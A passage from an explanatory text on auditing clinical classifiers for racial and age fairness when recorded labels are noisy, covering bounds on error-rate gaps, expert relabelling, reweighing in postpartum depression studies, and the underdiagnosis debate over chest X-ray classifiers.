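An auditor who has only the recorded labels can calculate a range for the true equalised odds difference, but not its exact value. The auditor can narrow that range by making assumptions about the label errors or by asking experts to review a sample of patients.

### The range that the records allow

Fogliato and colleagues assume one-sided noise, meaning the records miss some cases but contain no false ones. Their parameter α is the share of the whole group who are missed cases. In group B of the running example, where doctors missed 80 cases at random, α is 80/1,000 = 0.08. The missed-case rate m is larger, 80/200 = 0.40, because its denominator includes only ill patients. An auditor with an estimate of m can calculate α as recorded prevalence × m/(1 − m), here 0.12 × 0.40/0.60 = 0.08.

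Group B's records give four cells:

| | Recorded case | Recorded non-case |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | 96 | 144 |
| No flag | 24 | 736 |

The 80 missed cases are somewhere among the 880 recorded non-cases. Correcting a missed case's label moves the patient from the right-hand column to the left-hand one. The row stays the same, because the classifier's prediction has not changed. If the classifier flagged k of the 80,

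true TPR = (96 + k)/200

true FPR = (144 − k)/800

The records are compatible with any k from 0 to 80. The true TPR is therefore between 0.48 and 0.88, and the true FPR between 0.08 and 0.18. Theorem 3.2 of Fogliato and colleagues gives these limits for any group. Let a and b be the shares of the group who are flagged and unflagged recorded cases, and c and d the shares who are flagged and unflagged recorded non-cases. Then

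a/(a + b + α) ≤ true TPR ≤ (a + α)/(a + b + α)

(c − α)/(c + d − α) ≤ true FPR ≤ c/(c + d − α)

Group A's TPR of 0.80 and FPR of 0.10 lie inside group B's ranges, so the auditor cannot tell which group the classifier works better for. Each additional flagged case among the 80 raises group B's TPR and lowers its FPR, so the classifier is worse for group B on both rates if k is below 64 and better on both if k is above 64. The true equalised odds difference could be anything from 0 (k = 64) to 0.32 (k = 0).

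The formulas require α to be no larger than either c or d. The model that copied the records in an earlier example breaks this condition because it flagged none of group B's recorded non-cases. All 80 missed cases were therefore unflagged, so the true TPR is exactly 120/200 = 0.60. Using the formula anyway would give a range of 0.60 to 1.00.

Since α is usually unknown too, an auditor can try several values. The last column compares group B with group A.

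| Missed cases in B | True TPR | True FPR | Equalised odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.69 to 0.83 | 0.14 to 0.17 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| 40 | 0.60 to 0.85 | 0.12 to 0.17 | 0.03 to 0.20 |
| 80 | 0.48 to 0.88 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0 to 0.32 |

The same analysis can show how much noise it would take to overturn a finding. The records suggest that group B gets more false alarms than group A. Overturning that finding would take at least 63 missed cases, or 34% of the group's true cases, wherever they fall. An auditor with good evidence that doctors miss no more than a fifth of cases could therefore rely on it. The records support no such conclusion about TPRs, because even a few missed cases could make either group's TPR the higher one.

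These calculations assume that group A's labels are correct. If they are not, the auditor works out a range for each group and subtracts one from the other. Suppose doctors also missed a random 20 of group A's 200 cases. Group A's TPR would then lie between 0.72 and 0.82, and group B's could be from 0.34 lower to 0.16 higher. Sampling error adds further uncertainty because these limits treat the four cells as exact.

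### The COMPAS reanalysis

Fogliato and colleagues first applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial score of a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS had a higher FPR and a lower miss rate for Black defendants than for White ones. Some people attributed these gaps to different reoffending rates, but arrest records undercount reoffending.

The researchers assumed Black defendants' labels were correct and set α to 0.12 for White defendants, enough to make reoffending equally common in both groups. Under most assumptions about which White reoffenders had escaped arrest, the gaps in error rates were larger than those calculated from the recorded labels. Some assumptions eliminated either the gap in false positive rates or the gap in false negative rates, but none eliminated both.

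The same level of noise left other measures almost undetermined. The chance that COMPAS scored a random White reoffender above a random White non-reoffender was 0.69 according to the records, but the true value could have been anywhere from 0.51 to 0.84. It would reach these limits only if uncaught reoffenders all had very low scores or all had very high scores. The researchers consider the limits too cautious for most real situations because missed cases were spread across the scores in their simulations.

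Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, replaced the algebra with software that searches all the causal models compatible with the data. The software reproduced the COMPAS limits and lets an auditor change the assumptions, for example to allow false records but no missed cases. They ran it on 14 datasets common in fairness research, with wrong labels, missing patients and other data problems. Demographic parity was more robust than the measures that depend on outcomes. Equalised odds was less robust than the gap in either error rate alone because it takes the larger of the two gaps. In one census dataset, wrong labels for 5% of people and missing data for another 5% were enough to raise the upper limit for the equalised odds difference to its maximum possible value.

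### Narrowing the range with assumptions

If the label noise is class-conditional, meaning that doctors miss cases at random, the range narrows to a single value. The classifier then flags missed cases as often as recorded ones, so k is 0.80 × 80 = 64. Group B's true TPR equals its recorded TPR of 0.80, so the auditor needs α only to calculate the true FPR, which is 80/800 = 0.10.

Assuming class-conditional noise can produce a precise but wrong answer. In the version of the example where doctors missed the harder cases, the classifier flagged only 32 of the 80 missed cases, and the records show 112 flagged and 768 unflagged non-cases. An auditor who made this assumption would again calculate a TPR of 0.80, along with an FPR of (112 − 64)/800 = 0.06. The classifier would appear to find as large a share of cases in group B as in group A, with fewer false alarms in group B. Its true TPR in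 group B is 0.64, within the Theorem 3.2 limits of 0.48 to 0.88, and its true FPR is 0.10, within the limits of 0.04 to 0.14. For this reason, Fawkes and colleagues advise auditors to start with as few assumptions as possible and then see which added assumption determines the result.

A weaker assumption may be enough to determine the direction of the gap. With undertesting, it is often plausible that the classifier flags missed cases less often than recorded cases but more often than recorded non-cases. In the running example, it flags 80% of recorded cases and 16% of recorded non-cases, so k is between 13 and 64 and the true TPR is between 0.55 and 0.80. Under this assumption, the size of the gap remains uncertain, but the true TPR cannot be higher for group B than for group A.

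Some methods estimate the missed-case rate, m, from the records by assuming class-conditional noise and that some patients are certain to be ill. Those patients have a 1 − m chance of a recorded diagnosis, so m is estimated by subtracting the highest score of a well-fitted model from 1. But if even the clearest cases have only a 90% chance of being ill and m is 0.40, the highest score is 0.54 and the estimate of m is 0.46. Fogliato and colleagues tried two estimators of this type on the COMPAS data. For White defendants, one gave a missed-case rate between 0.12 and 0.18, depending on the model, and the other gave about 0.55.

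**Inverting known noise rates.** If validation studies supply both the missed-case rate m and the false-record rate f, an auditor can undo the mixing formulas. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derives the correction step by step. For one racial group it amounts to

true TPR = (flagged recorded cases − f × all flags) / (recorded cases − f × all patients)

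true FPR = ((1 − m) × all flags − flagged recorded cases) / ((1 − m) × all patients − recorded cases)

With m = 0.40 and f = 0, group B's TPR is 96/120 = 0.80 and its FPR is (144 − 96)/(600 − 120) = 0.10. The inversion also assumes class-conditional noise, so when doctors miss the harder cases, it gives the same wrong answer as before.

The two denominators equal the number of ill patients and the number of healthy patients, each multiplied by 1 − m − f. If m and f add up to nearly 1, ill and healthy patients are about equally likely to have a recorded diagnosis. Both denominators are then close to 0, and a small error in a count or an assumed rate can greatly change the result.

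A rare condition causes a similar problem even when the labels are fairly accurate. In the earlier made-up example with a prevalence of 5%, group B's false-record rate was 1%. With the correct f of 0.01, the inversion recovers the classifier's true TPR of 0.80. With an assumed f of 0.015 it gives 0.94, and with 0.02 it gives 1.14. An auditor can tell that 1.14 is wrong because a TPR cannot exceed 1, but could mistake 0.94 for good performance.

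In one of Sherwin's examples, the reference test has a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.90. Sherwin reports a corrected specificity of 1.00 for the new test, but the formula gives 1.015, which implies an impossible FPR of −0.015.

Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, tested an equivalent formula on simulated patients. It was accurate at moderate prevalence but could give impossible values when prevalence was below 10% or above 90%; at 1%, the average corrected sensitivity was about five trillion. When the test and the reference tended to err on the same patients, the correction failed regardless of prevalence. A second correction they tested gave no impossible values but was usually further from the truth. Sherwin suspects that they misread its source, and the formula they used is indeed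 the mixing formula, which adds the effect of label errors a second time instead of removing it.

### Relabelling a sample

Expert review can replace these assumptions with data. The auditor needs to know how many missed cases the classifier flagged and how many it did not, so the experts should review recorded non-cases from both sets. Suppose they review 100 of group B's 144 flagged recorded non-cases and find 44 who are ill. They also review 200 of the 736 unflagged ones and find 4. The auditor scales up each result:

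- flagged missed cases: 44/100 × 144 = 63.4
- unflagged missed cases: 4/200 × 736 = 14.7

The estimated number of true cases is 120 + 63.4 + 14.7 = 198.1, and the classifier flagged 96 + 63.4 = 159.4 of them. The estimated TPR is 159.4/198.1 = 0.80. The estimated FPR is (144 − 63.4)/(1,000 − 198.1) = 0.10.

The method does not depend on which cases the doctors missed. In the version with harder cases, the experts would find about 29 cases in 100 flagged patients and 12 or 13 in 200 unflagged ones, and the estimated TPR would be close to the true 0.64. The experts also need to check recorded cases and patients in group A, unless there is good reason to trust those labels.

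Most of the sampling error in the TPR comes from the few cases found among unflagged patients. Finding 4 cases in 200 patients is compatible with a true share of 0.5% to 5%, or 4 to 37 missed cases. This uncertainty alone allows a TPR from 0.72 to 0.85. The result for flagged patients, 44 in 100, is also imprecise, but its error allows only a TPR from 0.79 to 0.82. Most of the experts' time should therefore go to unflagged patients.

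Missed cases are harder to estimate in a real hospital. At the threshold of 9, the sepsis program that Dutta and colleagues studied left 155,478 recorded non-cases unflagged. If experts reviewed 200 of them, each case they found would represent about 777 missed cases. Even if they found none, there could be about 2,300 missed cases. The TPR could then be 0.59 instead of the recorded 0.82, assuming there were no missed cases among the flagged patients.

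**Experts who share the original bias.** If the experts overlook half of the missed cases in both samples, the estimated TPR in the running example stays at 0.80 and only the FPR is wrong, at 0.13. The result is much worse if they overlook the same kind of patient as the doctors and the classifier. In the version with harder cases, suppose the experts recognise the 32 missed cases that the classifier flagged but none of the 48 it did not flag. The estimated TPR is then 128/152 = 0.84, which is further from the true 0.64 than the recorded 0.80. Experts who can see the classifier's output might make this mistake, so the auditor should hide the output from them.

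*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) calls a similar problem the "biased ruler effect". Its models outline regions of an image, and the researchers measured how well each outline overlapped with a reference. When they raised label corruption in a set of celebrity photographs from 50% to 75%, the gap between groups fell from 11.4% to 10.0% when measured against the corrupted references, but rose from 5.5% to 17.0% when measured against the clean ones.

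Relabelling patients with software is cheaper, but it is no more independent. Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness*, compared six label-correction algorithms and, in one test, also used them to correct the test labels. One algorithm replaces each label with the most common prediction from several models trained on the same data. If those models have learned to miss mild cases in group B, the corrected labels will still record those patients as healthy. The researchers advise caution with this test because nobody can determine the unbiased labels.

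A similar problem arises if experts review too few patients from one group. In *Leveraging an Alignment Set in Tackling Instance-Dependent Label Noise*, Tjandra and Wiens (2023) train a model on a small set of reviewed charts to predict which other labels are wrong. They warn that the pattern the model learns may not hold for a group underrepresented in those charts.

### Getting more from a few expert labels

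Reviewing one discharge summary can take ten minutes, according to figures cited in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2025). At that rate, 300 reviews would take 50 hours. The paper's method, Infairness, gets more information from each expert label by also using data from patients whose records the experts have not reviewed.

Experts first label a random sample. Within each racial group, the auditor then uses that sample to fit a regression that predicts the true label from the classifier's score and other variables, such as age and sex. The regression gives every unreviewed patient a probability of being ill, and the auditor uses these probabilities in place of labels:

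estimated TPR = sum of probabilities for flagged patients / sum of probabilities for all patients

The regression can be wrong about individual patients and still yield an accurate TPR. If its inputs include both the score and the flag, its errors cancel out among flagged patients and among unflagged ones, and the estimate approaches the true TPR as the number of expert labels grows. An auditor could also add the recorded diagnosis as an input, treating it as evidence about the patient's condition rather than as the truth.

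Gao and Gronsbell audited a model that detects depression from the discharge summaries of intensive care patients in Boston. They had expert labels for 872 patients and none for another 28,766. Infairness reduced the variance of the estimated TPR and FPR gaps between White and non-White patients by at least 43.5%, which shrinks the margin of error by about a quarter. Neither gap was statistically significant.

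An older method assumes that scores follow a particular mathematical form. In one simulation where this was false, the method underestimated the true positive rate (TPR) gap. Its 95% intervals contained the true gap about 70% of the time with 400 expert labels. This fell to less than 40% with 1,000 labels, because the extra labels narrowed the intervals around the wrong value.

Infairness's intervals became less reliable in a simulation with only about 40 labelled patients in the smaller group. The patients whom experts label must also be chosen at random, although the auditor may fix how many come from each racial group. If the chance of review depends on the flag, as in the relabelling example, the auditor has to weight the reviewed patients to compensate.

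Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, use even fewer labels. Their method, SSME, combines the scores of several classifiers for the same task. It treats the patients as a mixture of ill and healthy people, estimates how the scores are distributed in each population, and uses these distributions to calculate each patient's probability of being ill. They tested it on predictions of critical outcomes for emergency patients in Boston, with 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled patients. Its estimates of accuracy, ranking and calibration within racial groups had 2.6 times less error than estimates from the labelled patients alone, but they did not test it on TPR and FPR gaps. Across all their tasks, the reduction in error when estimating accuracy fell from 5.6 times with 20 labels to 1.6 times with 100.

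SSME uses the same relation between scores and illness for every racial group, which is a serious weakness in an audit of group-dependent label noise. If the classifiers were trained on records that missed many of group B's cases, a patient in group B is more likely to be ill than a patient in group A with the same scores. SSME would then underestimate illness in group B and could hide the cases that the classifiers miss. Fitting the mixture separately for each group would avoid this but would require far more than 20 labels. At the 2.9% prevalence of recorded sepsis, more than half of random samples of 20 patients would contain no cases.

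## Repeating the audit with a different label: postpartum depression

Expert review is slow, so an auditor may prefer to repeat the audit with another label that the hospital already holds. For postpartum depression, many hospitals have both recorded diagnoses and patients' scores on a screening questionnaire. Researchers have audited models against each kind of label and found racial gaps in opposite directions.

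### Diagnoses in insurance claims

In *Comparison of Methods to Reduce Bias From Clinical Prediction Models*, Park, Hu and colleagues (2021) used claims from Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, for 573,634 women who gave birth between 2014 and 2018. Of these women, 55% were White and 38% were Black. The label was "clinically recognized" postpartum depression, which leaves out any woman whose depression no clinician noticed. After adjustment for other risk factors, White women's odds of a recorded case were 2.06 times those of Black women.

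One of their models, a logistic regression, flagged Black women 0.31 times as often as White women, and its true positive rate was 0.19 lower for Black women. The researchers also trained models on a second label from the same claims, use of mental health services after birth. For this label, White women's adjusted odds were only 1.37 times Black women's. The table compares Black and White women and includes some figures from the review *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models*.

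| | Depression: ratio of selection rates | Depression: TPR difference | Service use: ratio of selection rates | Service use: TPR difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.31 | −0.19 | 0.45 | −0.11 |
| Race removed from the features | 0.61 | −0.05 | 0.63 | −0.04 |
| Reweighing | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.85 | −0.02 |

The original model had smaller gaps when the label was service use, although the women came from the same claims database. Both labels depend on access to care, so neither measures how many women needed help.

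### How reweighing works

Reweighing changes how much each patient counts in training, so that the label looks unrelated to race. Suppose a training set contains 600 White women, 60 of them with a recorded diagnosis, and 400 Black women, 20 of them with one. The developer counts the women in each combination of race and label, then calculates how many there would be if the same share of each group had a diagnosis. That share is 80/1,000, or 8%, which gives an expected 48 diagnoses among White women and 32 among Black women. Each woman's weight is the expected number for her combination divided by the actual number.

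| | Actual | Expected | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, diagnosis | 60 | 48 | 0.80 |
| White, no diagnosis | 540 | 552 | 1.02 |
| Black, diagnosis | 20 | 32 | 1.60 |
| Black, no diagnosis | 380 | 368 | 0.97 |

During training, the developer multiplies the penalty for each wrong prediction by the weight assigned to that woman. The penalty for missing a diagnosed Black woman is now twice that for missing a diagnosed White woman, and race on its own no longer helps to predict the label in the weighted data. Selection rates among new patients can still differ by race, because other features vary between the groups.

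Reweighing leaves the labels unchanged. If clinicians missed depression in another 20 Black women, those women are still in the training data as non-cases, with a weight of 0.97. The extra weight on the 20 diagnosed women can make up for this only if the missed cases resemble the diagnosed ones. The TPR difference of 0.02 in the Medicaid study covers only diagnosed women.

Liu and colleagues suspected that the diagnoses at their medical centre reflected treatment more than illness, so in one version of reweighing they calculated the expected numbers from a published prevalence of one in seven. In the example above, this would raise the weight of a diagnosed Black woman from 1.60 to 2.86. Using one prevalence for everyone assumes that postpartum depression is equally common in each group, which is part of what an auditor wants to find out.

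On Liu and colleagues' 2019 data, the reweighed models had TPRs of 0.66 to 0.72, compared with 0.95 for the original model. Largely for this reason, they rejected reweighing and chose a model retrained without race, which had a TPR of 0.94. But they compared all the models at the same threshold, 0.3. Reweighing had barely changed how well the models ranked patients, so a lower threshold might have recovered much of the lost TPR.

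### Questionnaire scores as labels

Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles, screens all patients for depression after a live birth. In *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders*, Wong, Saini and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict the results for 19,430 patients from their health records. The hospital switched from the PHQ-9 questionnaire to the Edinburgh scale (EPDS) in early 2022. A patient screened positive if she reported suicidal thoughts or scored at least 5 out of 27 on the PHQ-9 or 8 out of 30 on the EPDS. The hospital sets these cut-offs lower than researchers usually do, to miss fewer patients.

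With this label, patients from racial and ethnic minorities had more recorded cases than non-Hispanic White patients. The models also flagged them more often and missed fewer of their positive screens.

| | Medicaid claims | Cedars-Sinai questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Black with White women | All other groups with non-Hispanic White patients |
| Group with more positive labels | White (odds ratio 2.06) | Minorities (odds ratio 1.47 on the PHQ-9, 1.38 on the EPDS) |
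| Flags | 0.31 times as often | 23.8 percentage points more often |
| TPR difference | −0.19 | 0.184 |
| Flags after reweighing | 0.79 times as often | 2.2 percentage points more often |
| TPR difference after reweighing | 0.02 | −0.018 |

The Cedars-Sinai figures are averages over several racial groups, three types of model and both questionnaires, so the largest gap between any two groups could be much bigger. The 95% interval for the difference in flag rates, 0.231 to 0.244, is also too narrow, because Wong and colleagues tested each model on 100 overlapping splits of the same patients but used a statistical test that assumes independent results.

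The models performed modestly, with a 60% to 64% chance of scoring a random patient who screened positive above one who screened negative. They also flagged minority patients far more often than the questionnaire results justified. With an odds ratio of 1.47, the share of patients who screen positive can differ by at most 10 percentage points between the two groups, whatever the overall rate. The gap in the share flagged was more than twice that. If 15% of White patients and 20% of the others screened positive, the published averages would imply a false positive rate about 24 points higher for minority patients. The equalised odds difference would then be about 0.24 because of false alarms, but the study reported only the gap in missed cases.

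The hospital's press release, *Machine Learning Used to Predict Postpartum Depression Risk* (2024), describes the models as more likely to "correctly identify postpartum depression in racial minorities". That is true of positive screens, but the models probably also gave minority patients many more false alarms.

### Why the direction reversed

In both studies, the model flagged more patients in the group with more positive labels. A model that can recognise race learns to give higher scores to the group with the higher recorded rate, which tends to raise that group's selection rate and TPR.

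Liu and colleagues' data show the first part of this pattern with one model and one kind of label. The share of non-White patients with a recorded diagnosis, divided by the share of White patients with one, was 0.48 at their medical centre in 2019, 0.64 there in 2020 and 1.01 in a network of other hospitals' records. The corresponding ratio of the model's selection rates was 0.40, 0.60 and 0.93. The model's TPR differed between the two groups by less than 0.07 in each dataset, so it passed their test of equal opportunity. Liu and colleagues warn that if clinicians had underdiagnosed non-White patients, the model's flags could perpetuate that underdiagnosis.

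The label is therefore a likely reason for the reversal between the Medicaid and Cedars-Sinai studies, but the studies also differed in other ways. The Medicaid patients all had low incomes and lived in several states, while the Cedars-Sinai patients gave birth at one hospital and many had private insurance. The Medicaid study compared two racial groups, the Cedars-Sinai study compared several, and their models used different features. Cedars-Sinai screened patients within nine days of birth, too early to detect depression that develops later, whereas a diagnosis appeared in the Medicaid claims only if a patient saw a clinician who recognised the condition. Researchers could isolate the effect of the label by training and testing models on both labels for the same women.

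The Cedars-Sinai records contain a partial comparison of this kind. White patients were less likely than minority patients to screen positive, but more likely than Asian, Black or Hispanic patients to have been prescribed psychiatric medication before delivery. A label based on prescriptions might therefore have reversed the gap in the same hospital. However, the prescriptions were from before delivery and the screening measured symptoms after it, so the two measures could disagree even if both were accurate.

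### What the second reweighing did

Whether the formula gives a group's positive cases more or less weight depends only on which group has the higher rate of positive labels. In the Medicaid data, it gave more weight to Black women with a diagnosis, whose number may have been too low because clinicians missed cases. At Cedars-Sinai, it gave less weight to minority patients who screened positive. For example, if 90 of 600 White patients and 80 of 400 minority patients screened positive, the weight would be 1.13 for a positive White patient and 0.85 for a positive minority patient.

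If minority patients really were depressed more often, the second reweighing removed useful information. Before it, the models' miss rate for positive screens was 18.4 percentage points lower for minority patients than for White patients; afterwards it was 1.8 points higher. Wong and colleagues had calculated the gap between the groups in the share of patients flagged to check whether the models reproduced the higher rates of illness known from earlier research. The reweighed models did worse by that standard because the gap was close to 0, although demographic parity would count this as success. They also ranked patients slightly less accurately for every combination of model type and questionnaire.

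Wong and colleagues acknowledge that reweighing may have introduced a bias against minority patients. The extent of any harm depends on rates that cannot be worked out from the averages. If the TPR for White patients stayed the same, the models would miss about 20 more of every 100 minority patients who screen positive. If the TPR for minority patients stayed the same and rose for White patients, the models would find more cases overall.

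### A model that flagged most Black women

Researchers who use questionnaire labels do not always conclude that a model favours minority patients. In *Predicting Prenatal Depression and Assessing Model Bias Using Machine Learning Models*, Huang, Alvernaz and colleagues (2024) collected records from 5,875 pregnant women at a Chicago hospital that serves mostly Black and Hispanic patients. They predicted PHQ-9 scores early in pregnancy, so the study concerns depression before birth. They treated scores of about 9 or more as cases and scores of 1 to 4 as non-cases, and excluded scores of 5 to 8 as ambiguous. They also excluded scores of 0 because some of those women might have concealed their symptoms. These and other exclusions left 2,414 women.

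Huang and colleagues concluded that their model was biased against Black women because it ranked them less accurately. The probability that it scored a random case above a random non-case was 0.55 among Black women and 0.69 among White women. Except for the TPR for Black women, the TPRs and selection rates in the table are approximations calculated from the study's other figures.

| | Black | Hispanic | White |
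|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,305 | 663 | 226 |
| Share with a high PHQ-9 score | 33% | 23% | 17% |
| TPR | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| FPR | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Selection rate | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

The model found a larger share of cases among Black women than among White women, but it did so by flagging 83% of Black women, so a flag would give clinicians very little information about a Black patient. Wong and colleagues had suggested that Huang and colleagues' model might have lower miss rates and higher false positive rates for minority women, and these figures are consistent with that. The equalised odds difference is 0.47 and comes from the gap in false positive rates. A hospital would conclude that the model favoured Black women if it looked only at missed cases, but that it favoured White women if it looked at how well the model ranked patients.

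The model did not use race as a feature. Being single, having an unplanned pregnancy and having public insurance all raised its scores, and all three were more common among Black women.

The figures for White women are based on only 38 cases. In Huang and colleagues' 2023 preprint, the ranking figure for White women was 0.85, compared with 0.69 in the published version. The researchers tested the preprint's model on a fifth of the data, which would have included about eight White women with high scores. For the published version, they tested the model on every woman in turn.

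### Interviews after a positive screen

A questionnaire score is also a proxy for depression. A low cut-off records depression in some women who don't have it. Wong and colleagues also cite studies in which low-income Black women reported milder symptoms than other women with the same diagnosis. If so, using the same cut-off for everyone would miss a larger share of their cases.

Burchfield, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rates of Major Depressive Disorder and Bipolar Disorder*, checked positive screens against a better standard, a structured diagnostic interview. Staff at a Pittsburgh maternity hospital screened women by telephone four to six weeks after birth, using the EPDS with a cut-off of 10. Trained clinicians then offered those who screened positive the interview, which used a fixed set of questions to reach a diagnosis.

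| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 2,279 | 12,311 |
| Positive screens | 441 (19.4%) | 1,417 (11.5%) |
| Women who had an interview | 298 | 790 |
| Major depression | 177 | 508 |
| Bipolar disorder | 85 | 163 |

Burchfield and colleagues report major depression in 40% of Black and 36% of White women with positive screens. Those percentages count women who were not interviewed as not having depression. Among the women interviewed, the shares were 59% and 64%, a difference that chance could explain. Adding bipolar disorder, which also causes depressive episodes, brings the totals to 88% and 85%. A positive screen was therefore about equally good evidence of a mood disorder in both groups, and false positives are unlikely to explain why Black women screened positive more often.

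If the women who screened positive but weren't interviewed were like those who were, about 11% of all Black women and 7% of all White women had both a positive screen and major depression. This is the opposite of the pattern in the Medicaid claims. It suggests that clinicians may have diagnosed a smaller share of Black women's cases, but poverty could also explain some of the gap in Pittsburgh. Black women in that study were much poorer than White women, whereas Medicaid covers mainly people with low incomes, so poverty would have less effect in the claims. The Pittsburgh clinicians also didn't interview anyone with a negative screen, so the study cannot show whether the EPDS missed more cases in one group.

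Other evidence is mixed. *Assessing the Racial and Socioeconomic Disparities in Postpartum Depression*, which used Maryland hospital records, found that Black women's adjusted odds of a recorded case were 0.31 times White women's, a larger gap than in the Medicaid data. But NNPHI's *Racial and Ethnic Inequities In Postpartum Depressive Symptoms, Diagnosis, and Care*, a summary of a survey in seven US jurisdictions, reports no significant racial difference in diagnosis, although women of colour were less likely to receive care. Kim and Cabadin (2026), in *Race/ethnicity, disability, and antenatal depression in the United States*, analysed a 2019 survey in which White women had higher rates of depression during pregnancy than Black women. An auditor should have evidence from the hospital's own patients before assuming that Black women's need is greater than White women's, or equal to it.

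### One model, two sets of labels

Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025) avoided the differences between populations by scoring one model against two sets of labels for the same patients. In *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, they trained a model to outline breast tumours on magnetic resonance images. The dataset had two outlines of each tumour, one by expert radiologists, which the researchers treated as the true label, and one by an existing program. They compared 349 women aged 40 or under with 349 women aged 55 or over.

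They measured agreement with the Dice score, which is twice the area that two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas. It is 1 for identical outlines and 0 for outlines that do not overlap. For three-dimensional scans, volumes replace areas. A prediction counted as a success if it scored above 0.8. The success counts in the table follow from the published differences and ratios.

| | Scored against experts | Scored against the program |
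|---|---|---|
| Successes, younger women | 189 of 349 | 163 of 349 |
| Successes, older women | 217 of 349 | 200 of 349 |
| "Demographic parity difference" | 0.080 | 0.106 |
| Ratio | 0.871 | 0.815 |

The model and its outlines were the same in both columns. Changing the reference removed 26 successes among younger women and 17 among older women, so the gap grew by nine patients. This is another case of the "biased ruler" effect. In this experiment the labels exaggerated a disparity, whereas Parikh and colleagues warn that flawed labels could hide one. The increase is small, and they give no margin of error for it.

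Flawed labels were more harmful in training. The researchers trained a second model on the program's outlines and scored it against the experts' outlines. The difference was 0.115, compared with 0.080 for the model trained on the experts' outlines.

A demographic parity difference normally doesn't depend on test labels. Parikh and colleagues used the usual formula, but defined Ŷ=1 to mean that the model produced a good outline. Judging whether an outline is good requires a reference, so their measure is a gap in accuracy. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, a later paper by the same researchers, instead uses "demographic parity" for the gap in the average probability that a model assigns to a pixel being part of the object. That gap depends only on the model's output.

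## Tracing a gap to the model, the patients or the labels: chest X-rays

A classifier may miss more cases in one racial group because it works less well for that group, because the patients differ in other ways, or because the labels are wrong. Researchers have disagreed since 2021 about which explanation applies to chest X-ray classifiers, although most have used the same public datasets.

### The underdiagnosis study

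Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained neural networks on three datasets totalling 707,626 images. MIMIC-CXR comes from the Boston hospital that also supplied MIMIC-IV, CheXpert from Stanford Hospital, and ChestX-ray14 from the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health. In their data, only MIMIC-CXR recorded patients' race, and race was missing for about 100,000 of its 371,858 images.

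The networks predicted a list of diseases and a "no finding" label for images that show none of them. The researchers defined underdiagnosis as the FPR for "no finding". A positive prediction here means that the patient is healthy, which reverses the usual meanings of false positive and false negative. This FPR is therefore the miss rate for disease (ill patients classified as healthy), and the false negative rate (FNR) is the false-alarm rate (healthy patients classified as ill).

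They applied the same threshold to all patients, chosen to give the highest F1 score. F1 combines the share of "no finding" predictions that are right with the share of "no finding" images that the model classifies correctly, and is low if either share is low. At this threshold, Black and Hispanic patients had higher miss rates than White patients. Women, patients under 20 and patients with Medicaid insurance also had high miss rates.

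The article shows the rates by race in a chart, but *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021) gives figures for similar models trained on two of the datasets. The threshold was set so that the model missed 20% of all ill patients. In MIMIC-CXR it missed 25% of ill Black patients and 17% of ill Asian patients, which implies about 19% for White patients. The equalised odds difference was therefore at least 0.08. This study also had race data for CheXpert, where the model missed 23% of ill Black patients.

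Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that groups with higher miss rates had lower false-alarm rates. They concluded that the model was selectively classifying patients in these groups as healthy. They argued that random error could not explain this pattern, because a model that was noisier for Black patients would make more errors of both kinds.

The argument rules out a model that is merely less accurate for Black patients. But a single threshold produces the same pattern whenever one group's scores lie closer to "healthy". This could happen because the training labels are biased, or because the group's patients are younger and have milder disease.

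### Population, prevalence and annotation shift

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, name three ways in which the data could differ between groups:

- **Population shift:** the groups differ in characteristics such as age.
- **Prevalence shift:** diseases are more common in one group.
- **Annotation shift:** the same signs of disease on an image get different labels in different groups, for example because doctors overlook disease more often in one of them.

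They point out that population and prevalence shift make the TPR and FPR rise or fall together. The original study reported the same pattern, since a lower FNR means a higher TPR. The two papers agree on how the error rates changed but interpret the change differently.

The difference in prevalence alone could account for the gap. In Glocker and colleagues' MIMIC-CXR sample, 31% of White patients' images and 38% of Black patients' images were labelled "no finding". Their model had a 0.85 chance of scoring a random "no finding" image above a random image with disease. Suppose a model ranks images this well in both groups, has normally distributed scores, and can recognise race, so that its scores reflect each group's recorded prevalence. At a threshold that misses 19% of ill White patients, it would miss 25% of ill Black patients, and its false-alarm rates would be 28% for White patients and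 21% for Black patients.

This calculation gives the same result whether the 38% is correct or is too high because radiologists overlooked disease in Black patients, but the two causes need different remedies. Bernhardt and colleagues suggest resampling, reweighting or adjusting thresholds for a population or prevalence shift. They consider new labels the most effective, and perhaps the only, remedy for an annotation shift.

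They also object that the original study split each dataset at random, so any pattern of labelling errors in the training set would also appear in the test set. An unfair model might therefore show no gap, like the earlier example of a model that copied the records, and a fair model might show one because it would find disease in images wrongly labelled "no finding".

The objection is correct in general, but a fair model would have produced a different gap from the one in the study. If radiologists had overlooked disease in Black patients, a fair model would have a higher recorded false-alarm rate for them, but the study found a lower one. The model's miss rate for Black patients would not rise, because the images labelled as diseased would still show disease, probably in its more obvious forms.

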